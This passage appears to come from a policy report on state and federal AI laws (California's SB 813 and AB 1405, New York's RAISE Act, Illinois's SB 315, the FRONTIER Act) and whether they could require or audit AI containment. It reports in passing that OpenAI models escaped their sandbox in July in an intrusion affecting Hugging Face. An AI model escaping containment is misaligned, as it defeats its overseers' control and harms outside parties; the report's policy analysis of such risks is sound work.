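Newsom signed two bills on 9 September that could eventually help the state check whether containment works. SB 813 lets California recognise expert organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. OpenAI announced its support for both that same day, only after the Legislature had passed them.

Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". An AI company may pay one of these organisations to assess it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and must report their findings to the Legislature. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

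The working groups may be the most useful part of SB 813 for OpenAI's proposal. Engineers from several laboratories, who have seen different sandboxes fail, would be well placed to draft the containment standard that California lacks, but the bill doesn't direct them to do so. Its criterion for an assessor's competence also refers to assessing a model "in operation", which may not cover a model still in training. A model taking a hacking test is clearly operating in the everyday sense, but the agency would do well to state in its criteria that this counts.

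SB 813 does not replace an amendment to SB 53 because no company has to use it. According to GovBuddy's online copy of the law, *SB 813* (2026), the chapter does not require any developer to hire an assessor or undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard under the chapter does not by itself create liability. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

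Companies might volunteer for audits to protect themselves in court. If somebody sues over harm from the development of a model, an audit that followed one of the identified standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier version of the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the person suing could show otherwise. Dropping this presumption weakened the incentive to get certified, but it also prevents a company in OpenAI's position from using a certificate to shift the burden of proof onto a victim such as Hugging Face.

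AB 1405 takes practical effect even later. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. Auditors must not have a financial interest in a company they audit or seek a job there during the audit. They may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle, and the public can report misconduct to the state.

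SB 813 covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Without a containment duty in state law, such an audit would cover containment only where a company's existing obligations involved it. If legislators added the duty to SB 53, a qualified auditor could check whether the sandbox complied with the law. Legislators would still have to make the audit compulsory.

The software industry group BSA thinks California is moving too fast. David London of BSA told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that AI standards are still developing through national and international efforts and that a separate state regime would add fragmentation. He has a point about timing, since auditors cannot certify compliance with a standard that doesn't exist. But the lack of a containment standard is also a reason to start drafting one soon, and the state could adopt a national standard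 if one appeared first.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws modelled on California's. OpenAI cites all three as proof that reverse federalism works, in which states pass similar laws until Congress turns them into a national standard. The Next Web describes the two later laws as stronger than SB 53, though their stronger provisions would have made little difference in July.

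Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The shorter deadline applies only to events that the law defines as safety incidents. The law's definitions draw heavily on SB 53's, so the July intrusion probably would not have been reportable in New York either, since it injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

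The version that New York's Legislature first passed, in June 2025, had a list of safety incidents similar to the one in SB 1047, so it would arguably have covered the July intrusion for the same reasons. New York moved closer to California's law partly by dropping that broader definition.

MLex reports that Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. California has no such requirement. Lehane describes the audits as independent verification of "key disclosures". They would show whether a company had told the truth about its safety practices, but not necessarily whether its sandbox could hold a capable agent. OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox in July even though it matched its design.

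Lehane lists incident reporting among the elements that all three states share. Illinois would have required a report in July only if its definition of an incident covers a break-in that injures nobody. Such a definition would differ considerably from California's. Neither Illinois nor California is known to require containment as such.

Reverse federalism has spread rules quickly. Three large states adopted broadly similar laws in about ten months, and Illinois showed that a later state can add to the common model without losing OpenAI's support. But states that copy a law also copy its gaps. If all three use an injury test, a developer can have a serious break-in without having to report it to any of them. To fix this, a state has to depart from the common model, and OpenAI's request would have California do so. This is consistent with Lehane's later remark that harmonising the rules does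 not mean freezing them.

Containment requirements depend less than transparency requirements on other states adopting similar rules. A developer can send different forms to different states, but it trains each model once, so an agent cut off from the internet to comply with California's rules is cut off everywhere. One state with a strong rule could therefore improve security nationally. A state rule would be more open to legal challenge than a federal one, however, because a company with data centres outside California might argue that the state has no authority over how it runs them.

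### Federal legislation

OpenAI still prefers a national law. In September Lehane summarised its federal blueprint as common rules on testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity protections, clear incident reporting, better national preparedness, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. "Stronger cybersecurity protections" is as vague as the request to California, and it leaves out the stated purpose of keeping models from getting past internal controls. Congress could therefore follow the summary by protecting model weights from theft without addressing containment.

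The bill that would most directly affect SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, a month after releasing their draft. MLex reports that the bill would require outside audits and override state laws that place "new substantive obligations" on frontier developers concerning frontier-risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting. It had not advanced by 10 September.

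Security is not on that list, but if California legislators amended the law to require developers to publish and follow a containment plan, a company could argue that this was a transparency rule and that federal law overrode it. A direct requirement to keep models inside their test environments would be stricter but easier to defend, because it regulates what developers do rather than what they disclose. OpenAI's separate request for prompt notice to victims would also be at risk, since a court could easily call it incident reporting.

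California has a reason to amend SB 53 before the federal law passes if "new" refers to obligations that states adopt after that date. Acting early would not help if "new" means anything beyond what the federal law requires.

Lehane has given two timetables for Congress. In August, according to The Next Web, he told the Guardian that he expected a national law in the first part of 2027, after a new Congress arrived. In September he wrote that Congress should act before it adjourned. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will die. If the FRONTIER Act is among them, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it just as California's legislators begin work on their own bills.

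California is unlikely to wait for Congress. Newsom wants Congress either to adopt the state's recommendations or to treat them as a minimum that states can exceed. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex that states will keep acting as long as the federal government does not, and predicted that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". A national law that sets a minimum would leave in place any California containment duty for companies training frontier models, while one that sets a maximum could remove that duty before it took effect.
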